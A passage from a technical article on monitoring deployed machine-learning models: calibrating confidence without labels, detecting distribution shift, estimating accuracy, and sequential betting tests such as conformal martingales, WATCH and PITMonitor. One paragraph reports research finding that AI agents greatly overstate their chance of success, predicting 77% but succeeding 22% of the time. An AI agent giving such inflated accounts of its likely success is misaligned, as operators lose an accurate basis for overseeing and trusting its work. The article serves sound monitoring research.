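BASC, the method that Zollo and colleagues propose, calibrates confidence without needing correct answers. They generate two replies to each calibration question and record whether the replies agree. One agreement is weak evidence, so BASC uses the agreement rate across many questions. If the two replies agree on 70 of 100 questions with a token probability near 0.9, BASC sets the confidence for such questions to 0.7. After calibration, the model needs to generate only one reply per question. Across the 36 combinations, BASC reduced the ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069.

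The gains were smaller when the calibration and test questions came from different collections. On general-knowledge questions, a version of BASC with a trained probe had an ECE of 0.157, compared with 0.290 for uncorrected token probabilities. It barely helped on mathematics, where the ECE was 0.095 compared with 0.101. Recalibrating the token probabilities without a probe raised their ECE on mathematics from 0.101 to 0.140.

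Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the calibration set grows. Their bound on the gap between the two shrinks slowly, so halving it takes more than 64 times as much data, and it no longer holds after a distribution shift. But because BASC needs no labels, the hospital could calibrate on the rota questions, using two replies to each of a few hundred. Confidence would then match agreement on rotas, but the proof doesn't show that agreement matches correctness. If both replies contain the same misreading of a staffing rule, BASC counts their agreement as evidence for the answer.

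Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may also help predict failure. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate, among other things, the effort each answer took and their own ability. These ratings often predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model improved AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, although this exaggerates the gain because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most informative on recall. For the staff rota, an operator would again have to decide whether the task is closer to reasoning or recall.

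### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading files, editing a program and running tests. Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each 95% likely to be right, and succeeds only if all of them are. The chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and zero if no two ever occur in the same attempt. Many agents can also notice a mistake and undo it, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

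*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. This avoids judging single steps, which is often impossible because many paths lead to a solution. The paper also warns against pooling confidences from every step and task into one score. If long attempts usually fail, a rule that lowers confidence after each step will appear to predict failure, even though it doesn't depend on what the agent is doing.

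Current evidence suggests that agents are far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after each task. Some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than standard reviews of the finished work, even though the reviewer had more information, but the differences were not always statistically significant. Perhaps finished work looks convincing even when it is wrong. Asking the reviewer to search for bugs gave the best calibration.

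*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Salesforce AI Research, 2026) uses a simple model to estimate an agent's chance of success, rather than relying on the agent's own estimate. The model uses features from the whole record of an attempt, covering both its overall course and its stability from moment to moment. Across eight benchmarks, this improved both calibration and the separation of successes from failures. The model has to learn from completed attempts with known outcomes, so for a new kind of long task, someone must first let the agent finish a number of attempts and then grade them.

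## What can be detected without labels

Checking a system's answers takes time, and for many systems the correct answers (labels) arrive months late or never. Operators would therefore like a monitor that uses only the inputs, answers and confidences the software already records. Such a monitor can detect changes in the inputs, but it can't determine whether the answers have got worse without an assumption about how inputs and labels are related.

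### Two worlds with the same inputs

The hospital's pneumonia score was correct for 820 of its 1,000 patients. Consider two scenarios for the next 1,000. In the first, nothing has changed and accuracy is again 82%. In the second, a new strain of pneumonia has reached the city. It infects 200 patients who would otherwise have had an ordinary cough, but their temperature, oxygen level and blood test results are the same as they would have been with the cough. The score still classifies all 200 as "no pneumonia", so accuracy falls to 62%.

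The argument that no label-free monitor can tell these worlds apart has three premises:

1. The monitor uses only the new inputs, the model's outputs, the old labelled data and perhaps some random numbers.
2. The model's outputs depend only on the inputs.
3. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds.

The second and third premises imply that the outputs also have the same distribution in both worlds. The first premise implies that the same is true of anything the monitor computes. If the monitor raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world, it raises a correct alarm 5% of the time in the second, which is no better than an alarm that goes off at random. Collecting data from more patients or using a better statistic won't help.

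This means no label-free method can detect every harmful shift or certify that a model is still accurate. It doesn't imply that harmful shifts are usually hidden. A real new strain would probably also bring more patients or higher fevers, so the third premise would fail and a monitor could detect the shift. The first premise fails when the system gets evidence about correctness from another source. For example, a coding agent that runs a program's tests learns something about whether the program works.

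In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a statistician who knows exactly both the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. They prove that the statistician can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X) for that data. If two remain possible, they differ on some inputs, so some classifier has a different accuracy under each. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier.

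Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption, and the choice of assumption can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the share of patients who score above 0.5 rises from 15% to 21.4%, as in the earlier epidemic. If this is a pure label shift, the score's accuracy is 73%. If instead only the mix of patients has changed, and those above and below 0.5 are each as likely to be ill as before, accuracy is 80%. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping normal distributions in which any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, regardless of the classifier.

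With the right assumption, though, unlabelled data can be enough. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects a change in label frequencies without observing any labels. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few inputs to shift together, as long as the other inputs keep the same relation to both.

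### Detectors of input drift

The simplest monitors only compare old inputs with new ones. Suppose again that the share of patients over 80 has risen from 10% to 30% and nothing else has changed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares one numerical input at a time between old and new data. For age, it is the largest difference, at any age, between the share of earlier patients at or below that age and the share of new patients at or below it. Here that difference is 0.2, at age 80.

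The population stability index, a standard tool in credit scoring, sorts an input's values into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bins. The index is 0.27 for the two age groups, and by convention a value above 0.1 counts as a significant shift.

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to separate old cases from new ones and measures its accuracy on held-out cases. If nothing has changed and the two groups are the same size, accuracy is about 50%. With equal numbers of old and new patients, the best classifier based on age group is 60% accurate.

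Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity of pairs within the old data, within the new data and across the two. For example, if similarity is 1 for two patients in the same age group and 0 otherwise, and these averages are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.66, the squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. In practice, similarity is a smooth function of all the inputs at once.

None of these numbers depends on the labels or on which inputs the model uses, so a harmless change in room numbers could set off all four detectors. Large samples also make tiny differences statistically significant. With 71,000 old and 89,000 new cases, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.007 is significant at the 5% level.

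### Eight tasks in one pandemic

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used samples of roughly those sizes to study how little such detectors reveal about damage. The supply-chain dataset had eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping point. For each task, Lee trained 50 LightGBM models, differing only in their random seeds, on records from before February 2020. LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Lee calibrated prediction sets with a 90% target on half of the records from February to July 2020, checked them on the other half, and tested them on records from after July.

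The table shows average coverage before and after July 2020. "Top input" is the most important input's share of the model's total reliance on its inputs.

| Task | Possible labels | Coverage before | Coverage after | Drop, points | Top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
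| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

Three detectors fired on all eight tasks: maximum mean discrepancy, the classifier test and the population stability index. The classifier separated old records from new ones with more than 99.9% accuracy. But the rank correlation between the detectors' readings and the drop in coverage was at most 0.19. (The alarm limit for the stability index was 0.002, far below the usual 0.1, so its alarms mean less than the others.)

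The low correlation is unsurprising, because an input detector gives the same reading for a dataset whichever model runs on it. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.50 for all five tasks that concern whole orders, but their drops ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. When Lee replaced LightGBM with CatBoost, a similar program, the drop for shipping conditions was 1.1 points instead of 71.6. The random seed also mattered, as median coverage for the shipping point was 89.9%, so most of the 50 models were close to the target and a few had collapsed.

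The models' own uncertainty was also misleading. On the three worst tasks, the entropy of the predicted probabilities fell, so an operator watching it would have concluded that the models were becoming more confident. Lee describes the worst models as confidently wrong. On four of the other tasks, entropy rose.

That may be only part of the explanation, because accuracy on those three tasks rose by 1 to 12 points. The nonconformity score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. A correct answer with confidence 0.98 therefore scores 0.98, which can exceed the threshold and leave the prediction set empty. Some of the misses may have been such correct answers. Still, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.18 to 0.63, so the confidences had become much less reliable.

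#### Reliance on one input

Lee proposes to predict the damage before deployment from how much a model relies on its most influential input, shown in the last column of the table. SHAP values split each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, and the measure is the average size of the largest input's contribution divided by the total for all inputs. If a model relies mostly on one input and that input takes values the model has never encountered, the other inputs can do little to correct the prediction. In two of the three worst tasks, the model relied most on the order number, and only 2% of order numbers occurred both before and after the shift.

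This measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop in coverage across the eight tasks, and 0.85 across 16 tasks from nine domains. Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if one input accounts for more than 40%.

The evidence for that rule is thin. Lee chose the 40% limit after studying the same eight tasks, and the limit wrongly flags the sales office, which lost almost no coverage. Of the eight further datasets, four had no real shift and only two lost more than 15 points. The rule caught only one of those two. Lee also tried five ways to measure concentration, and only the share of the top input correlated significantly with the damage.

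The measure also works poorly for other kinds of model, with a rank correlation of 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. Two neural networks relied on their top input for only 28% and lost 78 and 61 points. A vulnerability rating also doesn't show whether a harmful shift has occurred. When Lee repeated the experiment entirely on records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points.

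### Average confidence and its circularity

Another group of methods tries to estimate accuracy itself from the model's outputs. The most direct is to average the confidences on the new cases. If the model is calibrated on those cases, then

accuracy = E[P(correct | confidence)] = E[confidence].

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy if the model is calibrated on the new data. An operator can't use this estimate to check whether the model is still calibrated, because the estimate assumes that it is. Without that assumption, the estimate can be wrong by as much as the expected calibration error (ECE) on the new data, which the operator can't measure without labels.

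For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the average confidence in the score's answers ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") is 81.5%, very close to the true accuracy of 82% because the score's errors happen to cancel. With the new strain, the average is still 81.5%, but accuracy is 62%. Kivimäki and colleagues also derive a confidence interval, which here runs from about 79% to 84% in both cases. It accounts for randomness in individual outcomes but not for miscalibration.

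A test of the method used simulated data in which only the mix of easy and hard cases changed, with seven types of model and batches of 500 predictions. After the models were recalibrated on old data, the error of the accuracy estimate correlated with calibration error at 0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other. In the harder scenario under the strongest shift, LightGBM stayed nearly calibrated, and the estimate was off by only 1.1 points on average. Logistic regression became badly miscalibrated, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%. The estimate was off by 27 points, so a monitor would have shown almost no change.

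A variant starts from the model's old accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. It doesn't require calibration, but it assumes the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

### Thresholds and agreement

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence instead. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on old data. The method finds the confidence level that 80% of the old answers exceed, say 0.65. If only 70% of the new answers exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The model needn't be calibrated, but the method assumes that the share of answers above the threshold still equals the model's accuracy on the new data.

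They prove that this holds in a simple model with one reliable input and one misleading input whose link to the label weakens after the shift. It no longer holds if the range of the reliable input also changes. For example, if the clearest cases disappear, the method can overestimate accuracy.

Another method trains two networks from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree. The estimate is right only if the networks disagree as often as a single network is wrong, and it is too low if they share too many mistakes.

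The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates in tests by Garg and colleagues. They first applied temperature scaling using old data. The density-ratio weights correct only for changes in the distribution of confidences. In the last two rows, the networks sorted objects into 26 classes. The new photographs showed either the same kinds of object as the training data or other kinds from the same classes.

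| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Density-ratio weights | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 10.2 |
| Objects, unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 20.1 |

Thresholded confidence was best in every row, but on unfamiliar kinds of object it was still off by 20 points. Disagreement did worst on the reviews, perhaps because both networks started from the same pretrained language model and so shared many errors.

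In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, the ranking was usually reversed. For example, with LightGBM in the harder scenario, thresholded confidence was off by 4.5 points under the strongest shift, and average confidence by 1.1. The simulated data had only two inputs and plenty of training cases, so some models could learn the true rate almost everywhere. As shown earlier, such models stay calibrated under covariate shift. Image networks seldom do, which favours thresholded confidence. An operator would need to know which situation applies, but can't determine that from unlabelled data.

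Thresholded confidence is still widely used. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives each class its own threshold. *Ranked from Within* (2024) applies the method to large models that handle both images and text. It learns the threshold on a different benchmark, which adds the assumption that the benchmark and the new task have similar thresholds.

### Correcting the confidence first

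If only the mix of inputs has changed, an operator can use density ratios to estimate the model's accuracy on the new cases. The simplest method weights the old cases by these ratios and computes the model's accuracy on them. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, instead recalibrate the model's confidences on the weighted old cases, as described earlier. Their method, PAPE, then applies the same adjustment to the confidences on the new cases and averages them.

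In the earlier example of two age groups that share a score of 0.7, PAPE would replace 0.7 with the new rate of 0.58. It uses the adjusted values only to estimate performance, so the model's decisions stay the same. PAPE can also estimate other measures, such as the share of pneumonia cases that the model detects.

Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains on the new data after the adjustment. The circularity therefore remains, but instead of trusting the old calibration, the operator now has to assume that P(Y|X) hasn't changed and that the density ratios are accurate.

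The tests of PAPE used American census data from all 50 states. For each of five prediction tasks, five types of model were trained on data from 2015, and the estimators were fitted on data from 2016 and tested on data from 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 usable combinations of dataset and model, and 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, AUROC and the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Because the data were real, P(Y|X) could change, which makes the result more convincing than one from a simulation. But the population probably changed little in two years.

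Białek and colleagues give no guarantee under concept shift or for inputs outside the old range. Faulty data can also break the assumption. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, a recorded temperature of 39 no longer implies the same risk of pneumonia. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most work on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and studies cases in which the population and data quality change together.

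### Learning where the model fails

A developer can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This may be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognize the kinds of case on which the first does badly. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use such a predictor to flag cases that probably have a large error. They choose its threshold on old labelled data so that at most 20% of the flags are false. In deployment, they track the share of flagged cases and raise an alarm if it rises by more than chance can explain. (The next section describes the kind of sequential test they use.)

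For example, suppose the predictor correctly flags 8% of old cases as having large errors and wrongly flags another 2%, for a total of 10%. Later it flags 16% of new cases. If it wrongly flags at most 2% of new cases, at least 14% of new cases have large errors.

The key assumption is that false flags don't become more common, which fails if many new cases only look difficult. When the assumption holds, Amoukou and colleagues can limit the chance of a false alarm, but they can't guarantee that the method detects harm. In the world with the new strain, the predictor would rate the patients who received the 200 wrong answers as easy, so the share of flags wouldn't change.

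The method was tested on four tabular datasets by leaving some kinds of case out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, but the method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

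One experiment used census data, with an income classifier trained for each state on 2014 data and tested on other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but 2% of its alarms were false. On average, an alarm came about 430 cases after the shift began. An operator could reasonably act on an alarm from this method, but a lack of alarms would be poor evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

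### Asking for a few labels

A monitor can follow a gradual shift step by step. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called IUPM, which matches each new batch of cases to the previous one by optimal transport. This pairs cases so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. IUPM then carries the labels of the first batch along the chain of matches and uses them in place of the missing labels in the latest batch. The method assumes that similar cases in successive batches have similar chances of each label.

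The possible error grows with every step. If εᵢ is the average distance between matched inputs at step i, and Lᵢ limits how much a label's probability can change per unit of distance, the estimated accuracy is off by at most L₁ε₁ + … + Lₜεₜ after t steps. If each term is 0.01, the estimate can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points after 20 steps.

In one test, Koebler and colleagues rotated handwritten digits 180 degrees in 20 steps. IUPM's accuracy estimates were off by 10 points on average, compared with 49 for average confidence and 48 for thresholded confidence. On gradually distorted photographs, the average errors were much closer, at 5.4 points for IUPM and 6.6 for thresholded confidence.

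The researchers also trained a network to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934, then tracked its accuracy on portraits up to 2013. Accuracy was almost constant until 1966, then fell sharply and partly recovered by 1996. They suggest it fell because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's in the training data. IUPM was the only method tested that tracked the fall, but it needed new labels to track the recovery.

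The method requests those labels when its uncertainty passes a set limit, starting with the most uncertain cases. Uncertainty is high when a case is linked to earlier cases with conflicting labels. In a simulation with 100 batches, the method made 10 requests, each for half of a batch, which added up to 5% of all cases. Choosing cases at random took 23 requests to stay below the same limit. The average error of the accuracy estimate was about 2 points with both ways of choosing cases.

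But this choice of cases works only if the method assigns high uncertainty to the cases the model gets wrong. The 200 patients with the new strain resemble earlier patients who almost all had ordinary coughs, so IUPM would probably not select them, whereas a random sample would include some. If the hospital confirms the diagnoses of 50 random patients, the model should be correct for about 41 of them in the unchanged world and about 31 in the other. A rule that raises an alarm at 36 or fewer correct answers would be wrong only about one time in 20 in either world.

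## Alarms built on observed outcomes

The check on 50 random patients raises a false alarm about one time in 20, which is acceptable if the hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs it every day on 50 new patients, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed. The chance of at least one in the first two weeks is 51%. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms will probably ignore the next one, even if it is real.

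### Why repeated checking fails

Testing all the data since launch, rather than each day's data separately, still leads to false alarms. They come more slowly because the daily results are correlated, but random fluctuations eventually carry the average past the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard lower confidence limit that should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The limit met this target when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%.

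Companies that use one language model, the "judge", to grade another model's answers have the same problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a common way to compare such a judge with human graders, which is to repeat a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation. This method raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

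An operator can instead divide the 5% among all future checks, for example by giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i². The first check then has a 3% chance of a false alarm and the hundredth has a 0.0003% chance. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm within 5%, but it doesn't account for the overlap between successive checks, so it detects real changes more slowly than necessary.

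### Betting against the promised miss rate

A better method treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the hospital's prediction sets miss more than the promised 10% of diagnoses. After each patient, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(err − 0.1),

where err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The gambler chooses λ, between 0 and 10, before seeing the outcome. With λ = 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a hit multiplies it by 0.8. If the miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the miss rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

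The hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance of this ever happening in a fair or losing game to 5%. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, the average would exceed 1.

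The hospital can therefore check after every patient, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. This holds even if the patients are not independent or come from different populations, as long as the chance of a miss, given everything that has happened before, never exceeds 10%.

### How many labels an alarm needs

If the true miss rate is q, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

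q ln(1 + 0.9λ) + (1 − q) ln(1 − 0.1λ)

per patient. The best choice is λ = (q − 0.1)/0.09, which gives a growth rate of

q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. Dividing ln 20 ≈ 3.0 by it gives the typical number of labels before an alarm.

| True miss rate | Best λ | Growth per label | Labels before alarm |
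|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.22 | 0.154 | 20 |
| 15% | 0.56 | 0.0122 | 245 |
| 11.8% | 0.20 | 0.00171 | 1,750 |

The last row shows the attack on 2% of the hospital's traffic. For small increases, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the excess over 10%, so detecting an excess half as large takes about four times as many labels.

If the hospital confirms the diagnoses of all 50 patients a day, these delays are less than a day, five days and five weeks, plus the wait for each diagnosis. If it confirms only five a day, detecting the attack takes almost a year.

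The gambler doesn't know the true miss rate, so may choose a bad λ. With λ = 2.22, the best value for a 30% miss rate, the wealth tends to shrink when the true rate is 15%, so the alarm may never come. With the smaller λ = 0.20, a 30% miss rate takes about 84 labels to detect instead of 20. One solution is to divide the initial wealth equally among the three values of λ. The total then reaches 20 by the time the best third has grown 60-fold, which takes about 27, 335 or 2,390 labels, depending on the miss rate.

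### The cost of a long stable period

A gambler who bets against a good model loses steadily. With λ = 0.56 and a true miss rate of 10%, the gambler's wealth after 10,000 patients is typically about 10⁻⁴⁷. If the miss rate then rises to 15%, the gambler must first recover those losses, so the alarm takes about 9,150 labels to sound instead of 245.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay of a widely used family of betting tests can grow in proportion to the stable period before the change. They fix this by placing a small new stake at every step, so that some of the money has no history of losses. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the stable period, and they prove that no method can do better in the long run. In one simulation with a late change, restarting in this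 way cut the typical delay by a factor of about 350.

In the hospital example, suppose the stake for patient k is proportional to k^−1.1 and the stakes add up to 1. The stake placed when the change occurs must then grow about 5 million-fold to set off the alarm, which takes about 1,270 labels.

An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can detect changes faster. The operator requires the average time before a false alarm to be at least, say, 10,000 patients, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. With a full new stake at every step and an alarm threshold of 10,000, detecting a 15% miss rate takes at most about 750 labels, however late the change comes. Many early false alarms are possible even when the average time is long, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also guarantee that the chance of one within the first 500 patients is at most 500/10,000, or 5%.

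### Risk tracking

Operators may not have a promised miss rate to test. They may only know how well the model did on old data, and a slight decline may not matter to them. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the null hypothesis

new risk ≤ old risk + tolerance,

where the risk is the average of any bounded loss, such as the error rate, the miss rate or the Brier score. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the old risk once and update a lower limit for the new risk as labels arrive. The second limit is designed to hold at every moment simultaneously. An alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

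This test ignores harmless shifts, but it can miss some harmful ones. In one simulation, the old risk was estimated from 1,000 cases, and its upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured value. With a tolerance of 5 points and a measured miss rate of 10%, the alarm would go off only if there were evidence that the new rate is above 17.5%. A rise to 16% would exceed the tolerance but probably never set off the alarm.

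Podkopaev and Ramdas applied several distortions to images of handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Shifting the digit sideways looked least harmful to a human but was the only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored the coverage of prediction sets. Only the densest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the 5-point tolerance.

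Risk tracking can monitor calibration only indirectly, through the Brier score. That score also rises when outcomes become harder to predict. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 19% to 38%, the score's uncertainty term rises from 0.154 to 0.236, so the alarm could go off even if every stated risk is still correct.

If the population keeps drifting, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began. If the hospital's miss rate is 10% for the first 10,000 patients and then doubles to 20%, the overall average reaches 17.5% only after another 30,000 patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case so that earlier cases don't dilute the average, although the false-alarm guarantee then applies to the average time between alarms.

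*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk so far, but combines a few true labels with predictions of the missing ones.

### Conformal test martingales

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues test a broader null hypothesis, that the cases are exchangeable. They calculate the conformal p-value of each new case relative to all the earlier ones, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a gambler can bet on them. For example, a bet might multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, which is 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.90. This multiplier averages 1 when the p-values are uniform, so Ville's inequality applies. The wealth process is called a conformal test martingale.

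If the model's errors grow, small p-values become common and the wealth rises. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk and colleagues propose retraining a model when the wealth passes a threshold. In their test on wine-quality data, the wealth began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

These martingales compare new cases with earlier ones from the same stream, not with a standard of acceptable performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested them on a shift that cost a classifier more than 10 points of accuracy. When the shift was present from the first case, the wealth didn't grow, because the cases were exchangeable. When the shift came after 100 ordinary cases, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs. They also responded similarly to a slow harmful drift and a slow harmless one. Even after they detect a shift, the wealth can fall again as cases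 from after the shift come to dominate the comparison.

### WATCH: two martingales and a diagnosis

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal test martingales to tolerate shifts that reweighting can handle. Its null hypothesis is that the probability of each label given the input hasn't changed, and that any shift in the input distribution matches an estimated density ratio.

WATCH runs two martingales. The main one uses labels and starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale. The second uses only the inputs and measures how far each new input is from its nearest neighbour. When the second martingale passes a set level, a classifier starts estimating density ratios, which the main martingale uses to weight the old scores. Together, the results of the two martingales suggest a diagnosis.

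| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle | More patients over 80 |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct | The hospital starts admitting children |
| Low | High | Concept shift | A new strain with the same findings |

No monitor without labels could detect the case in the third row. The second row is ambiguous, because a new strain might also bring in more children. Two martingales can't distinguish an extreme covariate shift from a concept shift that coincides with a change in the inputs.

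Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless shift on US medical spending data. Coverage of the ordinary prediction intervals rose above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm. On photographs, it also raised no alarm for mild brightness changes that triggered the ordinary martingale, but it did raise one when 70% of the images had the strongest change.

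The next experiment measured how quickly WATCH and risk tracking detect a concept shift. The table gives the average delay over 200 runs, counted in labels. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, while in the last two, the average number of cases before a false alarm must be at least 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, average limit | Risk tracking, average limit |
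|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as risk tracking under the stricter limit, but much of that advantage disappeared under the looser one. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting doesn't explain the speed. One likely reason for the difference is that a p-value reflects the size of an error, whereas risk tracking here used only whether the interval missed. Risk tracking also has to detect a rise in the miss rate specifically, rather than any change.

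#### A correction to the theory

The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted an assumption that the false-alarm guarantee needs. The authors found the gap after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. The corrected version assumes "bag sufficiency", which means that once the collection of past cases is known, the order in which they arrived does not help to predict the next one.

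The counterexample has only three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. The third equals the second if the first two differ, and is another fair flip otherwise. Each weighted p-value is uniform on its own, but the second helps predict the third. A gambler who uses this can gain 8.3% on average on the third bet even though the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

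Independent cases under covariate shift satisfy bag sufficiency, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. But once the software starts to reweight, it compares every new case with the same fixed calibration set, and this shortcut needs another assumption. If that set contains easy cases by chance, the p-values will be too small for every later patient, and the wealth can grow without any further shift. Prinster and colleagues therefore state the guarantee for a calibration set whose scores match the true distribution exactly, which no finite set of continuous scores can do.

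### PITMonitor: a test of changing calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, a monitor designed specifically for calibration. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than the one observed. If the hospital's software gives a 30% chance that a patient will stay at most three days, and the patient stays exactly three, the PIT is 0.30. The PITs of a calibrated model are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If its forecasts are too narrow, too many PITs fall near 0 and 1.

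The null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which doesn't have to be uniform. PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones to obtain a conformal p-value, then bets according to a histogram of past p-values. With 100 bins, a p-value that falls in a bin with 2% of the histogram's weight gives a multiplier of eₜ = 100 × 0.02 = 2. The total wealth follows the recursion

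Mₜ = eₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with M₀ = 0 and wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)).

Here wₜ is the new stake placed at step t, as in the method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas. The stakes add up to 1, so with an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most 5%. The recursion updates all the bets at once without storing them separately.

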